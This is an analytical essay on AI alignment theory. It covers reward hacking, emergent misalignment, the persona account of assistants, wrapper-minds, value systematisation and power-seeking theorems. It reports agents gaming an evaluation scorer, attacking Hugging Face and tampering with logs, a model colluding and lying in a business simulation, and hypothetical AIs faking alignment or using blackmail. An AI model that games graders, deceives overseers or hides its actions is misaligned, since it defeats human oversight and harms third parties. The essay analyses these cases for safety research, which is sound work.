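Training sometimes does reward the wrong thing, as when a model gets a high score by reward hacking on a programming test. An agent that keeps doing this could want a high score, which would make it what Turner calls a grader optimiser. It could have a habit that training strengthened because it scored well, without any thought of the score. Or it could want to complete the task and not care which rules it breaks. The three explanations lead to different predictions once circumstances change:

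| What drives the agent | If the shortcut stops raising the score | If cheating scores well but leaves the task undone |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting a high score | Looks for another way to raise it | Cheats |
| A habit that scored well | Uses the shortcut anyway | Cheats if the situation resembles training |
| Wanting the task done by any means | Uses the shortcut only if it helps with the task | Does the task |

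Most incidents don't include such a change, so they fit more than one explanation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This looks like pursuing the task by forbidden means, because the lies made money. But profit was also the measure of success, so an agent that wanted only a good score would have behaved the same way.

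Researchers have also tested whether reward hacking spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a separate study of the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. A reader of their results pointed out that misalignment was rare on all but one of the tests and that the error bars were fairly wide.

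If the effect is real, something more general about the model seems to have changed. A narrow habit of cheating on programming tests shouldn't change how the model behaves elsewhere, and the effect is evidence that the model wants a high score only if the other misbehaviour would also raise its score.

The most detailed evidence about agents and scores comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

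Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat throughout the evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR concluded that they did so to understand how the scorer worked.

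A fixed habit can't easily explain this, because the agents responded to obstacles and tried new methods over several days. They also don't seem to have been attempting the intended task by forbidden means, since they put so much work into getting credit for cheating. Wanting a high score is the simplest of the three explanations. But training could also have produced a more flexible habit, such as finding out how the grading works before doing anything else. And if the agents took their task to be "get the scorer to accept an answer", wanting to complete the task and wanting the score would be the same.

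The incident therefore falls short of the demonstration that would change Turner's mind about reward. These agents did try to influence a scorer, but one evaluation can't show whether, in a range of settings, they would choose reward over finishing the task. An evaluation score also isn't necessarily a reward in Turner's sense, because it may never be used to train the model.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks future investigations should establish, among other things, whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it. If developers found such runs, they could identify where the behaviour came from by training similar agents without them and seeing whether it disappeared. To tell a wish for high scores from a flexible habit, they would still have to put the agents in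 situations where the two lead to different choices.

What agents write is limited evidence of their motives. A model that writes about satisfying the scorer may be reporting its motive, but Haiku's account of its addition was wrong even though it had no reason to conceal anything. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

### The Assistant as a character

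Marks and colleagues suggest why bad behaviour might spread from one setting to others. To predict text written by or about many kinds of people, a language model has to learn to simulate many kinds of character. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. On this account, the agent's values are largely those the model attributes to this character.

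Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and a 1% chance that it is a malicious one. A conscientious programmer adds a security flaw that nobody asked for 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. If training rewards the Assistant for adding such a flaw, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is malicious to 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. A malicious programmer might well be malicious in other ways, so the model's behaviour changes in conversations that don't involve code.

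If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security, both programmers would have supplied it, so the example would be no evidence of malice and the chance would stay at 1%. Experiments have followed this pattern. Training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people, but adding an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts prevented this.

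Marks and colleagues doubt that training works exactly like Bayes' rule, and some evidence doesn't fit. In the AI Security Institute's study, the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the *highest* average rate of misalignment. Those results are uncertain, so they are a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

Other evidence comes from a feature that researchers found inside GPT-4o. It strongly controls this kind of broad misalignment, and it also becomes active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The account also explains some odd statements about goals. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning as a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Training very probably did not reward an interest in paperclips, but an AI obsessed with them is a common character in writing about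 AI takeover.

It is unclear how much of an agent's behaviour the character explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop at any time. In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If developers trained it to keep users talking, for example, it could learn to switch to whichever character keeps a user talking longest. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it.

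A coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these views. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant a harmful task, which it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across many versions of the experiment. Before its training as an assistant, the same model gave the two results about equal probability.

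This supports the idea that models have preferences that affect more than their answers to direct questions. But a preference changed what should have been a prediction about a fair coin, which is strange behaviour for a planner. Anna's forecast of rain, for example, doesn't depend on how much she would enjoy the walk. The change also occurred in the user's part of the conversation, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking, which is hard to explain if only the character has aims.

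Marks and colleagues think large amounts of reinforcement learning might give future models aims that belong to no character. AlphaZero learned to pursue victory without any human text to imitate, so that aim can't have come from a persona. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they think it's plausible that the account will become less useful.

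### How human-like must safe motives be?

Even if the Assistant begins as a human-like character, training may leave it with some strange motives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that powerful AI systems with such motives would cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would leave little that people value. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that an AI could do this even if its motives were somewhat alien.

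On his account, safety depends mostly on whether the AI rejects options such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. He wants it to reject them because of what those actions are, not because of their consequences. An agent that wanted to minimise its own lies would tell one today to avoid telling five next week, but an agent with the motive he wants would refuse, even if it expected to tell the five lies as a result. Such an agent could still pursue a distant outcome when told to, since following the instruction involves doing so.

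Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Programs that recognise cats can fail on doctored pictures that would fool no human, so they don't see cats quite as people do, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. An AI's idea of honesty could likewise differ from a person's in odd cases, as long as it led the AI to behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually met. He also expects developers to limit the number of such situations. An AI with some desire for power may still not try to seize it if the available methods repel it or would probably fail.

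A standard objection is that an AI pursuing a difficult goal will look for ways round its scruples. If it won't lie, for example, it may mislead people without saying anything false. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem, particularly for an AI with many routes to power, and that strange motives make it harder to predict where the scruples will fail. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have such motives, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on them could work.

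He found it somewhat reassuring that current models mostly behave well in unfamiliar situations, and that when they misbehave, it is usually for reasons people can understand. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the first point, because hundreds of agents had a dangerous option and took it. The attack is consistent with the second, since students also try to find out how the examiner marks, but an understandable motive didn't make the agents safe.

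## Whether other minds would turn into maximisers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked towards one result for days. Many writers on AI expect a far more capable agent to pursue a single goal for as long as it exists, even if it didn't start out that way. In June 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect this, and in a follow-up post called such an agent a wrapper-mind.

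### One goal that never changes

According to nostalgebraist's first post, *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, much writing about AI takes three things for granted:

- An advanced AI has one final goal.
- Nothing the AI learns or thinks can change that goal.
- The AI's outermost process, the "wrapper", pursues the goal by choosing which of the AI's abilities to use and when.

Suppose such an AI wants paperclips and is good at chess. It can't work out how to win from its goal alone, so a separate chess routine chooses the moves, and the wrapper only decides whether a game is worth playing. All of the AI's skill is in abilities like this one, not in the wrapper. People have general abilities too, but their goals often change, and they often welcome the change.

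The definition requires a fixed goal, whether or not the agent's preferences are consistent. Money-pump arguments take an agent's preferences as given and concern only whether they are consistent, so they don't settle whether other minds would turn into maximisers.

The follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), describes a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind would use the thirty-year-old's abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might well notice that the idea was confused, but it wouldn't want to replace it with a better one.

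On this account, human values have to be revisable because they are about the same world as our beliefs. A parent may say they love their child no matter what, then hear of a machine that could replace the child's mind with Napoleon's and realise that their love has conditions.

The boundary isn't always clear. One reader imagined an AI that maximises the number of things people currently call "paperclips". If people began to use the word for teapots, it would make teapots. Its rule never changes, so it fits the definition, but what it pursues could change every year.

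A wrapper-mind is dangerous, according to nostalgebraist, because it pushes whatever it values to an extreme. If it shared nine of your ten values, it would have no reason to leave anything for the tenth. The case against wrapper-minds being inevitable is that people aren't wrapper-minds, and most machine-learning models don't seem to be either. AlphaZero's designers did put its network inside a search for winning moves, but the network plays well without the search. These examples are good evidence that an intelligent mind can do without a wrapper, but weaker evidence about minds much more capable than ours, which are the ones in dispute.

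### Building one on purpose

Vladimir Nesov, the most prominent critic of the follow-up post, agreed that human values aren't like a wrapper-mind's goal. But he thought people might eventually benefit from building a wrapper-mind to manage the universe for them, because it would waste far less than they would. AIs with messy values might reach the same conclusion. If their values were hostile to ours, the wrapper-mind these AIs built would be hostile to us too.

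Turner doubted that wrapper-minds are the best at achieving goals, at least if being one means searching every plan for the highest-rated one. But a wrapper-mind could have a fixed goal and still plan as Anna does, from a short list. A better reply to Nesov comes from nostalgebraist's own argument. The goal would stay fixed while whoever set it kept changing. If the eight-year-old had built a machine to fill the world with spaceships, the thirty-year-old would regret it. So a mind that expects to revise its values has a reason not to hand the future to a wrapper-mind, although it may decide that the efficiency is worth the risk.

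Agents might also become maximisers without anyone deciding that they should.

### When habits stop working

Tom's rule for free Saturdays depends only on the chance of rain. If Anna breaks her ankle, the rule will still send her and Tom along the cliffs on a dry day. To handle a case like this, Tom has to know what the rule was for and plan from that.

A commenter on Turner's third essay imagined that a pandemic closes value-child's school and he goes to live on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are now recorded videos that he can put off indefinitely. Because his habits of hard work formed in a classroom, few of them are active on the island. The commenter argued that value-child could wait for new habits to form, or he could adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal, look out for new distractions and make rules to avoid them.

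In another of the commenter's examples, a man who dislikes spiders bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He never pictures the night in detail, so he doesn't think of spiders, and his dislike has no effect until he wakes with one on his nose. If he had known "no spiders" as an explicit value, he would have checked the plan for spiders first.

Another reader accepted that checking helps, but asked why the man would care about the result. If nothing in him made thoughts of spiders unpleasant, he would note that the house had spiders and carry on. On this view, an explicit goal is one more tool, and an agent's shards determine when the agent uses it.

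Both readers could be right. An agent that can state a goal and plan from it does do better in unfamiliar situations. But value-child can plan his schoolwork this way in the morning and swim in the afternoon, so being able to plan from an explicit goal doesn't make that goal his only one.

### Training in many environments

Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* applies similar reasoning to training. Suppose training corrects an agent whenever it does badly by some standard, R. A habit that works in 99% of environments has a 90% chance of surviving ten random ones without a correction, but only a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Ruthenis argues that if training is diverse enough, every substitute for R will fail somewhere, and only an agent that aims at R itself will need no correction.

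He then argues that the agent will pursue only R. In some environments it will have very few resources, and any spent on another goal could make it fail. Over time, training would remove the other goals and strengthen the agent's tendency to seize every resource that helps with R.

A reply on the same page objected that good performance doesn't show what an agent wants. An agent that wants X, and knows that training will change it if it scores badly on R, will score well on R for the sake of X. Its scores therefore don't distinguish it from an agent that wants R. Ruthenis thought that such an agent would in effect have come to pursue R, but the critic pointed out that it would do so only until it could safely stop pretending.

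The critic also found the argument close to circular, because if an agent finished training without wanting R, Ruthenis could always say that the training had not been diverse enough.

Ruthenis then claimed, more narrowly, that some environments are too varied for an agent to store all the habits it needs, so it has to be able to invent new ones as it goes. He expected this ability to rank above the habits, with the power to suppress or edit them. The critic saw no need for the ranking, since an agent could use the ability when it didn't know what to do, store the new habits and carry on as before. By then, Ruthenis was no longer insisting on a fixed outer loop. He said the mechanism might be a wrapper or might emerge from the shards, and he expected something more convoluted than either. His remaining argument supports flexible planning much better than it supports a single fixed goal.

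### From many values to one

An agent might also simplify its own values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo defines value systematisation as learning to represent one's earlier values as examples of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

Suppose someone values honesty for its own sake. After studying moral philosophy, she decides that honesty, kindness and fairness all matter because they make people's lives go better. She becomes a utilitarian, and now lies whenever a lie would do more good. Her new value explains most of her old ones, but it overrules her commitment to honesty for its own sake. Ngo fears that an AI which values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources could similarly come to see them all as forms of gaining power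 over the world.

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which is an agent's wish to keep the values it has. In a toy example, an agent gets a penalty of one unit for the complexity of each separate value and w units for each firm judgement it has to give up. Keeping ten values gives a penalty of 10, while replacing them with one broad value that overturns four judgements gives 1 + 4w, so the agent should switch if w is below 2.25. Ngo expects early AIs of human-level generality to be more conservative than people because they have less need to save space, so he doubts that they would end up wanting something as alien as a particular molecular shape. Values can also get narrower. For example, an AI that wants resources might end up wanting money if it trains only where money is available.

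Ruthenis had once proposed that training gives a mind a drive to systematise. A young planner needs a target before it has any concept of R, so training might lead it to work out what its habits have in common and aim at that. He later gave this up and asked why anyone who values X, Y and Z would rewrite themselves to value W instead. In his new model, an agent that begins to think on a larger scale translates its values to that scale:

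value of a large-scale state = expected value of the small-scale facts, given that state

A minister might care only about whether Alice and Bob have jobs, counting each job as one. If each has a 90% chance of work in a strong economy and a 60% chance in a weak one, a strong economy is worth 1.8 to her and a weak one 1.2, so she will usually act as if she cared about the economy. But she would reject a reform that strengthened the economy if it were certain to cost Alice her job, because the result would be worth only 0.9, less than the 1.2 of a weak economy. Ruthenis thinks people drift towards broad values because they forget which ones they began with, and that an ideal agent wouldn't forget.

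Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to preserve. Someone who must neither lie nor betray a friend has no rule for cases where these duties conflict, or for deciding whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. A broader value would settle these questions, and a capable mind would want them settled. One reader asked why the mind couldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the time, as people do. Another suggested that it could add exceptions to its rules, much as expert chess players do.

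A reply to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* describes how old values might limit a new one. Someone who cares about not stealing, not killing and being nice finds that these values don't help her much in choosing a charity, so she considers utilitarianism. She looks for cases where it would overrule her existing values, and for each one she changes the theory, restricts it to choosing charities or drops it. This seems at least as common among people as complete conversion. Ngo himself notes that people feel little urge to systematise their tastes in food, and he accepts that his account is speculative.

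A value may also be hard to isolate, and so hard to generalise. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is not one concept, one plan or one piece of the brain. For example, meeting an old friend can bring a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the habits and expectations that made up the friendship are gone. The essay allows that a more coherent mind might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

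Reflection could also fix a goal instead of simplifying it. Another reply to nostalgebraist gives the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has a reason to escape. Both could gain by agreeing on a compromise goal and changing themselves to pursue it permanently. But the child who loved spaceships and the physicist he became had no such conflict. An agent has a strong reason to fix its goals only if it expects its later self to work against something it cares about now.

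### Goals that bargain

In *ricraz s shortform*, Ngo complained that defenders of shard theory were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglected how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. In 2025 he offered an answer other than systematisation, which he called coalitional agency. In his account, the agent's goals remain separate and bargain over what it does.

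Suppose Anna has ten free hours. One of her goals gains 3 points for each hour of music, and another gains 2 for each hour of accounting. An agent that maximised the total would spend all ten hours on music and score 30. A standard bargaining rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, instead maximises the product of the parties' gains, where the parties here are the two goals. With m hours of music, the product is 3m × 2(10 − m), which is highest when m is 5. Anna would then spend five hours on each activity, and the goals would score 15 and 10.

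This rule still maximises a number, but not an expected utility. If Anna had to spend all ten hours on one activity, either choice would give a product of zero. A fair coin toss between them would give the goals expected gains of 15 and 10, and a product of 150. The coalition therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

An observer could still find a utility function that fits the original five–five split. If a point from music counts for 2 and a point from accounting for 3, every hour is worth 6 however she spends it, so the split ties with all the others and the function doesn't explain why she chose it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts still applies, since the goals might agree on fixed weights in advance and then act as one maximiser. Whether they would agree depends partly on whether they can trust each other's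 claims, because fixed weights reward a goal that exaggerates how much it stands to gain.

### Who would win a fair fight?

Wei Dai warned that an AI that gave up argmax would lose out to one that kept it. He had in mind an even contest, such as economic competition from equal starting points, where a small advantage could be enough to win. If two firms start with the same capital, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 6%, the second will be about 2.6 times as large after a century.

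Turner replied that argmax is the weaker strategy, because it wastes computation on finding plans that could fool the agent and on resisting them. He estimated that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions.

Dai asked whether this was still argmax, but over a smaller set of plans. He also pointed out that people who fund charities receive many proposals, some of them designed to win money, and respond by improving their evaluations rather than concluding that comparing proposals is hopeless. Turner agreed that funders should do this where such applicants already exist, but said that someone designing an AI from scratch shouldn't build such applicants into it.

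The evidence on how agents plan favours Turner. MuZero, for example, did much worse when its search ignored the policy network. Competition rewards the planning methods that work best with limited computing power, and exhaustive search isn't one of them for hard problems.

His reply is less effective against a version of the argument about motives. An agent that reinvests everything will outgrow one with the same abilities that spends half its income on music and friends, even if both plan in the same way. This creates pressure towards a single goal, but only in a long contest with no effective rules. There is also some pressure in the other direction when rivals can partly inspect an agent's goals. The agent may then gain by changing them, for example by coming to value keeping its promises, because others could make deals with it that they would never risk with an agent whose only goal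 was to make paperclips.

### Does a hard task make a planner dangerous?

Some researchers think the danger comes from the plans themselves. They expect that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something very difficult, such as a major new technology, would involve acquiring resources and removing obstacles, including people, because these steps help with almost any task. If so, searching for plans that work is dangerous whatever the planner wants, even if the planner only prints the plan for someone else to carry out.

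Critics tested this reasoning on a different task, beating a chess grandmaster. It seems to imply that most of the plans that would succeed involve gaining power, yet chess programs win by playing good moves.

A defender answered that chess programs consider only moves on the board. An AI that looked for the plan most likely to win in the real world might use blackmail. For example, it might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he would realise the AI knew about his affair and lose on purpose. The critic granted that scheming might make victory more certain, but replied that an AI can do the task very well without it. If good play wins 999 games in 1,000, blackmail can add at most one more win, so selection for winning would favour blackmail only slightly.

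The disagreement is about which tasks resemble chess. The designer of a chess program can limit its search to moves on the board because good moves are enough to win. Nobody knows whether an equally limited search could solve the hardest problems in science or AI alignment. The critic agreed that alignment is much harder than chess.

A related argument is that an agent can't have large effects unless its actions build on each other. A builder who keeps knocking down the walls he puts up will never finish a house. This supports having a steady aim throughout a project, but people build houses and run space programmes without a single goal that governs everything else they do.

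### Seeking power without maximising

An agent might seek power without becoming a maximiser at all. The result that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers many rules besides maximising and quantilising, and they use the game *Pac-Man* to illustrate it. In a simplified version, suppose that going left ends with a ghost catching Pac-Man, while going right leads to either cherries or an apple. Assign the utilities 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in each of the six possible orders, then apply different decision rules:

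| Decision rule | Orders in which Pac-Man survives |
|---|---|
| Take the outcome with the highest utility | 4 of 6 |
| Take the middle one | 4 of 6 |
| Take the one with the lowest utility | 4 of 6 |
| Always go to the ghost | 0 of 6 |

The first three rules favour survival equally because Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes, the cherries and the apple, and dies only with the ghost. Whenever such a rule picks the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with that of the cherries makes it pick the cherries, and swapping it with that of the apple makes it pick the apple. Each ordering of the utilities that leads to the ghost therefore corresponds to two that lead to survival.

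Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable if changes to its settings can redirect it in this way. The settings needn't be utilities. One of their example rules takes a whole number from one to six and chooses A if the number is one and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five settings out of six. Their "stubborn" rule always chooses A, so no setting can redirect it and the result doesn't apply to it.

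In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extends the reasoning to what agents learn in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Turner also warns that highly retargetable training could eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

The theorem counts the settings that lead an agent to resist shutdown, but developers don't choose settings at random. If they trained an agent to accept shutdown in every situation, it could do so even if most other settings led to resistance. So the theorem isn't enough to predict what any particular agent will do. But it does show that an agent isn't safe just because it optimises less or its goals keep changing.

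### Promoting peace peacefully

In the arguments about hard tasks and power, the agent picks a result first and then looks for any means to it. Peli Grietzer rejects that picture in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), which draws on virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character instead of rules or results. An earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, gives the basic formula, "promote x x-ingly", which means that an agent promotes peace peacefully, or science scientifically.

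A peace-maximiser would start one war to prevent two. An agent that promotes peace peacefully would refuse, but unlike one that merely obeys a ban on war, it would also use its intelligence to negotiate. Peace is both its aim and a limit on its methods. Grietzer argues in *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* that people act rationally when their actions fit into practices, which contain their own standards and develop themselves over time. A mathematician doesn't need a final goal to know that threatening a referee doesn't prove a theorem, and her idea of good mathematics will change as she does more of it.

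Agency based on practices is an alternative to both the wrapper-mind and a loose bundle of habits, since a practice can guide someone through new problems without a fixed goal. Grietzer argues that such agency is natural and effective, and that it would suit AIs meant to support human flourishing. One reader liked the formula but couldn't accept that it would be natural for AIs.

Mathematics and friendship are also favourable examples, because people spent centuries working out how to do them well. An AI facing a problem with no established practice would have less to guide it. The formula does not select good values either, because an agent could promote conquest by conquering. But if training could produce a peaceful agent, its scruples would be part of what it wanted, so it would have less reason to look for ways round them.
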